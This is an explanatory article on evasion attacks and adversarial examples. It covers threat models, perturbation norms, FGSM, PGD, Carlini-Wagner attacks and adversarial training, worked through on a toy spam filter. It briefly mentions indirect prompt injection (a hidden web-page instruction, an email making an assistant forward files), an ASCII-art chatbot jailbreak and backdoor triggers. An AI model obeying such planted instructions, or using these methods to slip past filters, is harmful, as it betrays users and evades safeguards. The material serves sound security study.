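# Evasion and functional adversarial attacks on deployed AI models: how they differ from adversarial examples and how they are tested

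## How can someone change a trained model's output without touching the model?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. Many of these attacks change the system's input and leave the system itself alone. A spammer cannot edit the filter on somebody else's mailbox but does write the message that the filter classifies, and that is often enough to decide the result. Similarly, malware authors write the files that virus scanners check, and an attacker can put a sticker on a road sign that a car's camera will photograph. An attacker can also influence a chatbot by putting text on a web page that the chatbot may process.

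Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. An evasion attack is an attempt to get such an input past a deployed model, typically a detector or a classifier. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a rarer term, "functional attack", for an attack optimised for a whole set of inputs rather than for each input separately. People often use the three terms interchangeably. The mechanics are much the same, and a spam filter with three features is enough to show them.

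### A spam filter with three features

A classifier works on numbers, so the first step is to turn each email into a few of them. These numbers are the features. Let *a* and *b* measure two suspicious things about a message (sales phrases, say, and links to unknown sites), and let *c* count words that are common in ordinary office mail. The filter multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and subtracts a constant:

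*s* = 2*a* + *b* − 1.5*c* − 1

The result *s* is the score. If it is above 0, the threshold, the filter blocks the message. Otherwise the message goes through.

A message with *a* = 1, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, written (1, 1, 0), has a score of 2 + 1 − 0 − 1 = 2, so the filter blocks it. The sender then adds two harmless words, which raises *c* to 2 and lowers the score to 2 + 1 − 3 − 1 = −1. The filter lets this version through, although the sales pitch and the model's weights haven't changed.

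Real filters of this type are much larger but hardly more complicated. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek trained two of them on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users, using just under 290,000 features. In one of the two, a naive Bayes filter, a word's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. Words that are more common in legitimate mail get negative weights, as *c* does here.

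The messages that score exactly 0 form the decision boundary. For the toy filter, this boundary is a flat plane in the space of (*a*, *b*, *c*) values. For a neural network, it can be curved. An attacker has to change the message so that it crosses the boundary.

Lowering the filter's threshold to −1.5 would catch the disguised message, but it would also block an email with none of the three features, (0, 0, 0), because that email scores −1 too. Moving the threshold to reduce false negatives (spam let through) increases false positives (legitimate mail blocked), and vice versa.

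The weights come from training. A learning algorithm goes through emails with known labels and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the right answer. For a spam message, one common loss is ln(1 + e^(−*s*)), which gives 0.13 for the message (1, 1, 0) and 1.31 for its disguised version. The algorithm decides which way to adjust the weights using the gradient, the list of rates at which a quantity changes when each of the numbers it depends on goes up a little. Training takes the gradient with respect to the weights, while an attacker holds the weights fixed and takes it with respect to the features. For the toy filter, the gradient of the score is the list of weights, (2, 1, −1.5), whatever the message. In a neural network the gradient differs from one input to the next, so the attacker has to recompute it as they change the input.

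### Attacks on inputs, on training and on secrets

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of the field (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), separates the training stage, when an algorithm fits the model, from the deployment stage, when the finished model handles new data. Evasion attacks happen during the deployment stage.

Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker inserts or alters training data, or tampers with the model's parameters, so that the model is already wrong when it goes into service. Suppose mislabelled spam lowered the weight on *a* from 2 to 0. The message (1, 1, 0) would then score 0 and pass without being altered. Backdoor attacks usually need both stages, because the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later puts the same pattern into an input.

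Privacy attackers also send inputs to a deployed model, but they don't need its answers to be wrong. They use the answers to learn things such as whether a certain person's record was in the training data or what the model's weights are. In practice, a privacy attack can help with evasion, since a spammer who works out a filter's weights from its outputs can then calculate the smallest change that gets a message past it. Other inputs do damage without causing a wrong answer, by increasing the time or power the model uses. Vassilev and colleagues classify these energy-latency attacks as availability attacks.

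### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

A claim that an attack works is incomplete without a threat model, which is a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field's first decade, splits the goal into several choices. The attacker may want one particular message delivered, or any message. The attacker may also want one particular wrong answer, or any wrong answer. The second choice doesn't apply to a spam filter, which can give only one wrong answer for each message. It does apply to a robot vision system described in the survey, which sorted objects into 28 classes. Getting that system to label a bottle of laundry detergent as a cup is a stricter goal than getting any wrong label. Some papers call an attack "targeted" if it seeks a particular wrong answer, but Biggio and Roli use the word for an attack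 on particular inputs.

A white-box attacker knows the training data, the features, the learning method and the finished weights. This attacker can solve 2 + 1 − 1.5*c* − 1 = 0 for the toy filter and find that *c* has to reach 4/3, so two extra words are enough. Few real attackers know this much, but Vassilev and colleagues explain that the main reason for white-box testing is to test a system against the worst case.

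Black-box attackers know little or nothing about the model beyond its answers to their queries. A spammer might open an account protected by the filter, send test messages to it and see which ones arrive. Grey-box attackers have partial knowledge, often assumed to include the model's features and type but not its weights or original training data. They can collect similar emails, train a substitute filter, design a disguise that gets past it and then try that disguise on the real filter.

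Biggio and Roli doubt that anyone attacks with no knowledge of the system. They give the example of a malware detector that classifies programs by their behavior when run. Padding a malicious program with code that never executes won't affect this detector, however many queries the attacker sends. The attacker needs at least some idea of what kind of features the system uses, so a "black-box" result shouldn't be taken to mean that the attacker knew nothing about it.

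Capability is the part of the threat model that depends most on the application. A spammer can add words freely but cannot delete the sales pitch, so in the toy filter *c* can increase but *a* and *b* cannot change. PDF files have a similar limit, because adding an object is easy but removing one without corrupting the file is difficult. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first appeared in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked malware detectors that count keywords in a PDF's structure, and they therefore allowed the counts only to increase.

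### Measuring the size of a change

Tests usually cap how much the attacker may change, and for that they need a measure of size. Write the change as a list δ = (δ₁, …, δₙ), with one entry for each feature. Three measures, called norms, come up constantly:

- The L0 norm is the number of features that change at all: ‖δ‖₀ = the number of entries with δᵢ ≠ 0. (Strictly it is not a norm, since doubling a change does not double its L0 value, but the name has stuck.)
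- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²).
- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single feature: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.

The choice matters. Here are two ways to get the message (1, 1, 0) through the toy filter, assuming for now that features can take fractional values and that the sender can also lower *a* and *b*.

| Change to (*a*, *b*, *c*) | New score | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
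|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, +2) | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (−0.5, −0.5, +0.5) | −0.25 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.5 |

The limit on the norm is called the perturbation budget, usually written ε. An L-infinity budget of 0.5 allows the second change, but the first far exceeds it. With an L0 budget of 1, only the first is allowed. A filter can therefore pass one test and fail the other on the same message.

A fourth measure, the L1 norm, adds up the absolute sizes of all the changes. It suits the PDF case, where it equals the number of added keywords. Biggio and Roli note that on images, L2 and L-infinity limits normally lead to slight changes in every pixel, while L1 limits lead to large changes in a few. None of these norms measures whether the altered email still sells anything or the altered PDF still carries a working exploit. Constraints like the ones on *a* and *b* have to ensure that.

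Any single budget is also somewhat arbitrary. Biggio and Roli recommend raising it step by step and plotting the model's performance at each level, because a classifier that is more accurate than another without an attack may be less accurate under one.

### From spam in 2004 to images in 2014

Spammers were padding their messages with innocent words before anybody had a theory of it. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modeled the practice as a game between a classifier and an adversary, in which every change to a message counts against the adversary. One of the paper's collections held 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. With the lowest of the three penalties tested for blocking legitimate mail, a naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the 481 unaltered spam messages. When the adversary could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481.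 A second filter, which took the adversary's best strategy into account, missed only 93 of the altered messages and blocked no legitimate mail. This result assumes that each side knows the other's parameters, which Dalvi and colleagues thought unlikely in practice.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption of perfect knowledge. Their attacker could send messages to the filter and see only whether each one was blocked. In simulations on the Hotmail data, the median number of test messages the attack needed ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the word list. The attack usually came close to the fewest word changes that would disguise the message. The median disguise took 23 to 34 word changes against naive Bayes and 10 to 12 against a maximum entropy filter. These figures leave out the runs in which the attack never got started, which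 were 16% for naive Bayes and 28% for maximum entropy. In the remaining runs, maximum entropy took fewer changes to evade, even though it was the more accurate filter on ordinary mail, with 31% fewer false negatives at the same rate of false positives.

The companion paper on good words measured how much this feedback helps an attacker. Without sending any test messages, an attacker could get half of the blocked spam past either filter by adding 150 or fewer words that are common in ordinary English and rare in spam. With test messages, 30 words were enough. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam on average, probably because so many spammers were already using them.

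All of these filters were linear, like the toy one, and for some years researchers hoped that filters with curved decision boundaries would be harder to evade. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear PDF malware detector succeeded on only 0.025% of malicious files. Biggio and Roli argue that the attack was designed to beat linear classifiers and was too simple for this one, so its failure was weak evidence that the detector was safe.

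Biggio and colleagues used the gradient instead, changing each file's features step by step in the direction that lowered the score. Linear detectors almost always failed after 5 to 10 added keywords. Nonlinear support vector machines (a standard type of classifier) withstood more. Neural networks at first looked much more robust because their score was nearly flat far from the boundary, so the gradient gave no useful direction. When the researchers added a term that pulled each file towards known legitimate ones, the attack succeeded far more often.

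Szegedy and colleagues developed gradient-based attacks independently, in a paper that circulated from late 2013 (Biggio and Roli date it to 2014, when the peer-reviewed version was published). They wanted to understand what deep networks for object recognition had learned, so they searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter the network's answer. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected the changes to be visible, but found that people could barely see them. The result drew far more attention than a decade of work on spam had. It also spread the idea that an adversarial example has to be a minimal change. Biggio and Roli consider this a misconception, because a spammer who can add ten words to a message has no reason to stop at two that barely get it past the filter.

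## How do evasion attacks, functional attacks and adversarial examples differ?

An adversarial example is an input, and an evasion attack is the use of that input against a deployed model. NIST uses "functional attack" to describe how the attacker optimised the input. All three terms can apply to the same attack, and their published definitions conflict.

### The input and the act

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, lists making an adversarial input and using it as separate techniques in ATLAS, its catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. *Craft Adversarial Data* covers preparing an input that will have the attacker's desired effect on a model, and *Evade AI Model* covers using it, for example to get past a malware scanner. The second step can come much later, because an attacker who can query the model may check that an input works and then save it.

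In the toy spam filter, the message (1, 1, 2) becomes an adversarial example once the sender adds the two harmless words. The evasion attack happens when the sender mails it. If a researcher writes the same message to study the filter and never sends it, it is still an adversarial example, but no attack has happened.

Biggio and Roli treat evasion and adversarial examples as synonyms, labelling one box in their chart of attacks "Evasion (a.k.a. adversarial examples)". Vassilev and colleagues nearly do the same. They describe evasion as generating adversarial examples, and their glossary has an entry for "adversarial example" but none for "evasion attack". *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), an earlier NIST draft that NIST has since withdrawn, had glossary entries for both. It defined an evasion attack as manipulating inputs at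 test time so that a trained classifier gets them wrong.

### Does the change have to be small?

The disagreement about size goes back to the founding papers. Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial example", minimised the change itself:

minimise *d*(*x*, *x*′) subject to *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*)

Here *x* is the original input, *x*′ is the altered one, *f* gives the model's answer and *d* measures the distance between the two inputs. Biggio and colleagues wanted to get past detectors. They fixed the largest change the attacker could make and looked for the input with the lowest score *s*, which is the one the detector would most confidently pass as harmless:

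minimise *s*(*x*′) subject to *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *d*max

The two methods disguise the message (1, 1, 0) differently, assuming the sender can only add harmless words. The smallest change, raising *c* to 4/3, only just gets the message through. A sender who can add up to three words raises *c* to 3 and gets a score of −2.5. If the filter's operator then lowers the threshold to −0.5, the filter catches the minimal disguise but still passes the three-word one. Biggio and Roli therefore recommend minimal changes for studying how sensitive a model is, and maximum-confidence attacks for testing its security.

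Later definitions often required the change to be small. Tabassi and colleagues defined an adversarial example as the result of a "small but intentionally worst-case perturbation" of a clean input. *When Not to Classify* (2017) described evasion itself as changing inputs in ways that people cannot perceive. By that definition, padding spam with office words isn't evasion, because anyone who opens the message can see the words.

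In NIST's current glossary, Vassilev and colleagues define an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. The definition no longer mentions the size of the modification, but in the main text they still describe adversarial examples as similar to the original input and often imperceptible to humans. Their list of real-world evasion attacks includes people who wore wigs and masks to get through identity checks, which doesn't fit that description.

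MITRE's definitions are broader. MITRE notes that attackers typically keep a change small or confined enough that people don't notice it, but that human perceptibility "may not always be a concern". It also counts deepfakes as a means of evasion, including against systems that check a face or a voice.

A further problem is that a deepfake may have no original to resemble. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) make this point about image spam in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, since the spammer draws the whole advertisement from scratch to get past the filter. They found no consistent definition of "adversarial example" in the literature and adopted a broad one from Ian Goodfellow and others. It covers any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err, whether or not the attacker started from an existing input.

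### What has to go wrong?

Definitions also differ on what counts as success. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) describes evasion as manipulating samples "to avoid detection". That fits spam and malware but not an impostor at a face check, who needs the system to find a match. Vassilev and colleagues describe adversarial examples as inputs that the attacker can move into any class they choose, which covers the impostor. But this description is too strict for attacks that only need to produce any wrong class, which Vassilev and colleagues also count as evasion.

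*When Not to Classify* defines a successful attack as one that makes the classifier change its decision and disagree with the human consensus. If an impostor gets in by wearing a prosthetic mask that fools both the camera and the guard beside it, the attack doesn't meet this definition, because the software and the guard agree. Gilmer and colleagues argue that an impostor who has to pass a guard would prefer such a mask to a disguise that fools only the software.

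MITRE's list of effects includes misclassification, missed detections and maximizing a model's energy use. Vassilev and colleagues put energy attacks in a separate category from evasion, although the word "misbehave" in their glossary could easily cover them.

They also list evasion only among the attacks on predictive AI, which includes classifiers and detectors, and they put attacks on generative AI, such as chatbots, in separate categories. However, their section on evasion includes an example of a chatbot that censors a forbidden term in plain English but gives harmful information when somebody draws the term in ASCII art, a picture made of typed characters.

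Most of these conflicts disappear if the definitions include fewer conditions. An adversarial example can be any input that somebody has altered to make a deployed model go wrong, however large or visible the change. A deepfake submitted to a face check counts even if no original photo exists, because the attacker has altered what the system receives. An evasion attack is then the use of such an input to get the answer the attacker wants, typically from a detector or classifier. Limits on the size and visibility of the change, and on the attacker's goal, belong in the threat model, where readers can see and dispute them.

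### Three meanings of "functional"

In a functional attack, as NIST uses the term, the attacker optimises the attack for a whole set of inputs in a domain. Suppose the toy filter has blocked three messages with scores of 2, 0.8 and 5. Each harmless word lowers the score by 1.5, and fractional values are allowed again. Instead of solving a separate problem for each message, an attacker could make the same change to all three, such as adding 1.5 to *c*, which lowers each score by 2.25.

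| Original score | Smallest increase in *c* that frees the message | Score after adding 1.5 to *c* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | −0.25 | passes |
| 0.8 | 0.53 | −1.45 | passes |
| 5 | 3.33 | 2.75 | blocked |

The shared change frees two of the three messages. It is larger than either of those two needed, and it would have to be 3.33 to free them all. In return, the attacker doesn't have to calculate anything for the next message. The same padding will get any message with a score of up to 2.25 past the filter, including messages the attacker hasn't written yet. In general, the attacker looks for a single change *v*, within a budget ε, that works on as many inputs in the set as possible:

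maximise the share of inputs *x* with *f*(*x* + *v*) ≠ *f*(*x*), subject to ‖*v*‖ ≤ ε

Vassilev and colleagues' main example of a functional attack is the universal perturbation, a single noise pattern that causes errors on most of the images an attacker adds it to. Tabassi and colleagues' 2019 glossary of 104 terms has an entry for universal perturbations but none for "functional attack".

Vassilev and colleagues also apply the term to some backdoor triggers, the patterns that set off a backdoor planted during training, when they spread across the whole image or vary with the input. A trigger that varies isn't a single fixed change, so the definition fits it only if it also covers a fixed rule for producing changes. For example, a spammer could add two harmless words for every sales phrase. The number of added words would differ between messages, but the spammer would work out the rule only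 once.

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, use the word for something else. They compare two threat models, which differ in how the attacker may alter the features of a single input:

additive: (*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) → (*x*₁ + δ₁, …, *x*ₙ + δₙ)

functional: (*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) → (*f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ))

In these formulas, *f* is a function that the attacker chooses and is separate from the model. The additive threat model allows a different change to each feature, while the functional threat model applies one function to all of them, so features with equal values must stay equal. If three pixels have brightness 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2, an additive attacker could change them to 0.3, 0.7 and 0.1. A functional attacker has to give both 0.2 pixels the same new value, and could produce 0.3, 0.75 and 0.3.

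This restriction keeps outlines and shading intact, so the attacker can make larger changes before anyone notices. Laidlaw and Feizi still limit the function in two ways. No value may change by more than a set amount, and similar values must change in similar ways, so an attacker who lightens the green pixels must also lighten the yellow-green ones. Laidlaw and Feizi recolour images in their experiments, but they suggest other uses, such as replacing a word with a synonym throughout a document.

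An attacker can also combine the two threat models. Suppose the attacker may change the brightness of a whole image by up to 20% and then change each pixel separately by up to 0.05. Brightening can raise two pixels from 0.5 to 0.6, and the separate changes can then move them to 0.65 and 0.55. Brightening alone would keep the two pixels equal, and the separate changes alone could move each by at most 0.05. Laidlaw and Feizi prove that, for any greyscale image that isn't too dark, such a combination allows changes that neither threat model allows alone.

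Laidlaw and Feizi choose a new function for each image, so their attack isn't functional in NIST's sense, despite the paper's title. NIST calls an attack functional if it applies the same change to many inputs, while they call it functional if it applies the same function to all the features of one input. An attack can meet either definition or both. A fixed noise pattern added to a thousand photos meets only NIST's, and a recolouring made for one photo meets only Laidlaw and Feizi's. A single recolouring fitted to a thousand photos meets both.

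"Functional" is also used more loosely for inputs that change what a system does and not just which label it gives, such as an email that makes an AI assistant forward private files. Neither the two NIST glossaries nor the two ATLAS entries define the word this way. The closest term in NIST's current glossary is "integrity violation", which means forcing a system to perform against its intended objectives and produce the outputs an attacker wants. The loose use may come from software engineering, where engineers call what a program does its functional side. Vassilev and colleagues follow that usage in their entry on side channels, where they call a program's running time and memory use "non-functional characteristics".

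"Behavioural attack" is a clearer name for the loose sense, although it isn't an established term. Its boundary is somewhat blurred, because a wrong label can also change behaviour, as when a car misreads a stop sign and fails to brake. The name is most useful when the system's wrong action doesn't come from a wrong label, as with the assistant that forwards files.

### The dispute over small perturbations

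Gilmer and colleagues argue that most research on defences against adversarial examples has studied an attack that nobody has a reason to carry out. They found that well over fifty papers used much the same rules. The attacker receives a randomly chosen input, may change it by up to ε in some norm, and wins if the model then gets it wrong. Many of these papers cited security as their motive. Gilmer and colleagues compared the rules with what attackers of real systems can do, and sorted the possibilities into five groups:

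- **Indistinguishable perturbation.** The attacker starts from a given input and has to make a change that no human can detect.
- **Content-preserving perturbation.** The attacker starts from a given input and may change it visibly, as long as the content survives. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, and the viewers won't mind.
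- **Non-suspicious input.** The attacker may present anything that looks genuine to a person. People banned from a building might wear any disguise that the guards at the door would take for a normal face.
- **Content-constrained input.** The attacker may send anything that carries a certain payload, such as an advertisement or working malware.
- **Unconstrained input.** Anything goes, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition.

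They found plausible cases for every group except indistinguishable perturbations. They accept that a less noticeable attack is often better for the attacker, who can deny it more easily or keep using it for longer. But a defence that stops only invisible changes won't stop an attacker who can make a visible change or start from a different input instead.

Gilmer and colleagues argue that an attacker could more easily put a bag over a stop sign or knock it down than alter it slightly so that self-driving cars misread it, which is the attack many papers imagine. The simpler attacks take no knowledge of machine learning and work in any light and from any angle. Signs also fall over in the wind, so the cars' designers have to deal with missing signs anyway.

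Norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Gilmer and colleagues point out that moving an image sideways by one pixel is hard to see but is usually a large change in any of the common norms. In an extreme case, a row of pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, so every pixel changes by the maximum amount although the picture still shows the same fine stripes. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 rules out this shift but allows faint noise over the whole image.

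The main reply is that small perturbations are used to measure how far a model relies on details that people don't use, rather than how secure it is. If a change is too small to alter what a picture shows, the right answer stays the same, so any new answer from the model is an error. Researchers can therefore count errors over thousands of images without anyone labelling the altered versions.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason to think that models do rely on such details. It attributes adversarial examples to "non-robust features", patterns in the data that predict the right label very well but that small changes can destroy and people can't make sense of. The paper reports that these features are widespread in standard datasets. The toy filter's count of harmless words is roughly analogous, although people can understand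 a word count. Office vocabulary does indicate legitimate mail, so a filter that uses it will be more accurate on ordinary messages, but a sender can change the count at will without altering the sales pitch.

If this account is right, adversarial examples aren't simply a result of overfitting, which is when a model learns accidents of its training data that don't hold elsewhere. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) stresses this point, because the features also help models label new data. The account would also explain why an adversarial example made for one model often fools another, since both may have learned the same useful pattern. The explanation isn't settled. Vassilev and colleagues list it only as a possible one, and the title of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) names a rival, the idea that a network represents more features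 than it has neurons, so that the features overlap.

The reply defends small-perturbation tests well, but it doesn't answer the objection about security. Gilmer and colleagues accept that there are other reasons to study small perturbations, and criticise papers that claim to make systems more secure. Failing the test shows that the model depends on something a tiny change can disturb. Passing is less informative, because it shows only that the test found no such dependence within that norm and budget, and a model that withstands faint noise may still fail when the image moves by a pixel. "The right features" are also partly a human choice. Ilyas and colleagues describe the problem as a mismatch between the robustness that people specify and the geometry of the data, so a non-robust feature is one that people don't want the model to use, not a false one.

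### Classifying six cases

A noise image that researchers compute in a laboratory is an adversarial example whether or not anyone uses it on a deployed system. A wig worn to a face check is an evasion attack, but it counts as an adversarial example only if the definition allows large changes. Each change is for a single input or person, so neither is a functional attack in NIST's sense.

When an AI assistant follows an instruction hidden in a web page, the attack fits the wording of NIST's glossary because the altered input makes the model misbehave. But Vassilev and colleagues classify it as indirect prompt injection, not evasion. It would be closer to evasion if a content filter read the page and the hidden text made the filter label the page as safe.

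A backdoor trigger can look just like a patch that works on any scene, because in both cases the attacker adds the same pattern to many images and gets the same wrong answer. But the trigger depends on a weakness that an attacker planted in the model, which is why Vassilev and colleagues class backdoors as poisoning. The patch exploits a weakness that the model picked up in normal training, so it would probably still work on a clean copy of the model, where the trigger normally wouldn't.

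| Case | Adversarial example | Evasion attack | Functional attack (NIST's sense) | Functional threat model | Behavioural attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory noise image | Yes | Only if someone uses it on a deployed model | No | No, each pixel gets its own change | No |
| Wig worn before a face check | Yes, unless the definition requires a small change | Yes | No | No | No |
| Patch that works on any scene | Yes, the scene with the patch in it | Yes, when used on a deployed model | Yes | No, it changes only the pixels it covers | No |
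| Global recolouring | Yes | Yes, when used on a deployed model | Only if one recolouring is fitted to many images | Yes | No |
| Instruction hidden in a web page | Yes, on NIST's glossary wording | Usually not; NIST calls it indirect prompt injection | Only if the attacker optimised it for many requests or pages | No | Yes |
| Backdoor trigger | On the glossary wording, yes, but it needs a poisoned model | No, NIST classes it as poisoning | Yes, if optimised for a set of inputs | Only if it applies one function to every feature | Depends on what the attacker planted |

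## How are adversarial examples found with full access to the model?

Anyone with a copy of a model can calculate adversarial examples from its gradients. The best-known robustness figures for image classifiers come from these white-box tests.

### Two problems for two questions

A tester can fix the budget and look for the change that does the most damage within it:

maximise *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

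Here *x* is the input, *y* is its correct label, δ is the change, θ stands for the model's weights and *L* is the loss. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) based both attack and defence on this problem. Solving it gives the model's robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly when an attacker can change each one by up to ε.

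Alternatively, the tester can look for the smallest change that alters the model's answer, as Szegedy and colleagues did. This shows how close each input is to a failure. It is more informative than testing at one budget, because knowing the smallest successful change for every input would let the tester work out the robust accuracy at any budget. It usually takes more computing, though, and a tester who only cares about one budget doesn't need it.

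### The fast gradient sign method

The cheapest attack solves the fixed-budget problem in a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moved every feature by the whole budget, in whichever direction raises the loss:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*(θ, *x*, *y*))

The symbol ∇ₓ*L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, and "sign" replaces each of its entries with +1, −1 or 0. The size of an entry doesn't matter because an L-infinity budget lets every feature move by up to ε.

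For a spam message, the toy filter's loss rises as the score falls. The score's gradient is (2, 1, −1.5), so the attacker lowers *a* and *b* by ε and raises *c* by ε, assuming again that fractional values are possible and that the sender can lower *a* and *b*. The message (1, 1, 0) then scores

2(1 − ε) + (1 − ε) − 1.5ε − 1 = 2 − 4.5ε

The message passes the filter once ε exceeds 0.444. For the other two messages, with scores of 0.8 and 5, the thresholds are 0.178 and 1.111. These three distances determine the filter's robust accuracy on the three messages at any budget. It is two out of three at ε = 0.2, one out of three at 0.5 and zero at 1.2.

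A budget of 0.444 is large for a filter with three features, but the budget an attacker needs shrinks as features are added. Suppose a filter has 1,000 features, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may change each feature by 0.1. Each change shifts the score by 0.001, and the attacker can make every shift go in the same direction, for a total of 1. With three such features, the total would be 0.003. In general, the total shift is ε*mn*, where *n* is the number of features and *m* the average size of a weight. Even a small photo of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 features, because each pixel has three colour values.

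Random noise of the same size changes the score far less. If each of the 1,000 features moved up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the effects would cancel out and the score would typically shift by about 0.03. This is why a model can handle a grainy photo but still fail on one with a fainter pattern calculated to change its output.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear, so many tiny effects add up in them much as they do in the filter. Earlier explanations had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity. One piece of evidence is that a linear model fails too. They trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. People can still read the altered images because the originals are almost pure black and white. A neural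 network trained on all ten digits got 89.4% of images altered this way wrong. Training a network on images with random noise barely lowered the error rate, to 86.2%.

For the linear model, the method finds the most damaging change the budget allows. It only approximates that change for a neural network, because the direction that is best at the start may be a poor one halfway through the change.

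### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ*L*(θ, *x*ₜ, *y*)))

1. **Start.** The attacker picks a random point within the budget around the original input.
2. **Step.** They compute the gradient there and move each feature by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
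3. **Projection.** If the step has gone over the budget, the operation Π moves the input back to the nearest allowed point.
4. **Restarts.** After a set number of steps they note the result, then start again from another random point and keep the most damaging input.

With an L-infinity budget, projection clips each feature separately. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.50, the budget is 0.03 and α is 0.01, so the pixel must stay between 0.47 and 0.53. If the random start puts it at 0.52 and the next two steps raise it to 0.54, projection returns it to 0.53. When the changes exceed an L2 budget, projection scales them all down by the same factor until their L2 norm is ε.

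Restarts help because the loss can have many separate peaks, and a climb from one starting point reaches only one of them. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and reached peaks that were far apart but nearly equal in height. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, although they accepted that a few isolated, much higher peaks might exist.

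The number of steps and restarts still affects the result. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attack and tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes. When the attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, the network's accuracy was 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. For a network trained on handwritten digits, going from 40 steps and one start to 100 steps and 20 starts lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 89.3%. Only the attacks changed in these comparisons, so a robust accuracy figure means little unless the tester also reports the attack method and the number of steps and restarts.

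### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, worked on the smallest-change problem. Its difficulty is the condition that the model's answer must change. An answer jumps from one class to another, so it gives a gradient-based search nothing to follow. They replaced the condition with a penalty *g* that falls smoothly as the input gets closer to the class *t* that the attacker wants:

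minimise ‖δ‖₂² + *c* · *g*(*x* + δ)

*g*(*x*′) = max(*Z*ₒ − *Z*ₜ, −κ)

*Z*ₜ is the network's raw score for class *t*, before it turns the scores into probabilities, and *Z*ₒ is the highest raw score among the other classes. With κ = 0, the penalty reaches zero when *Z*ₜ equals *Z*ₒ. With a larger κ, the search continues until *Z*ₜ exceeds *Z*ₒ by κ, which produces an adversarial example that the model misclassifies with more confidence.

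The constant *c* sets the weight of the penalty relative to the size of the change. For the toy filter, the penalty with κ = 0 is the score, or zero if the score is negative. With *c* = 0.4, the best trade-off leaves the message with a score of 0.55, so the filter still blocks it. Once *c* reaches about 0.55, the score falls to 0, and the change is (−0.55, −0.28, +0.41), with an L2 length of 0.74. The fast gradient sign method's change at ε = 0.444 has a slightly greater L2 length, 0.77, but its largest change to any single feature is smaller.

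Nobody knows the right *c* for a neural network in advance. If it is too small, the attack fails, and if it is too large, the first steps move too quickly towards the target class and the final change is larger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a binary search, raising *c* when the attack fails and lowering it when the attack succeeds. In one comparison they ran 20 rounds with 10,000 gradient steps in each, or up to 200,000 steps per image, compared with one step for the fast gradient sign method.

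They also had to keep every pixel between 0 and 1. Clipping pixels to that range can leave the search stuck at the edge, so they wrote each pixel as ½(tanh(*w*) + 1), which stays in the range for any *w*, and searched over *w* instead. They then rounded the pixels to the 256 brightness levels of an image file. Because rounding can undo a very small change, they adjusted pixels one at a time to restore it.

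The choice of penalty mattered more than the method of keeping pixels in range. Of the seven penalties compared, the worst was the standard training loss, which earlier work had mostly used. It produced changes to the image about three times as large as those from the best penalty. The resulting attacks, one each for the L0, L2 and L-infinity norms, succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

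### Adversarial training and its cost

The main defence to come out of this work is adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues write it as one problem inside another:

minimise over θ the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

The training program handles the inner problem, the attack, by running PGD against the current model on each batch of images. It then handles the outer problem as in ordinary training, adjusting the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images, which keep their original labels. With 7 PGD steps, each weight update takes eight gradient computations instead of one.

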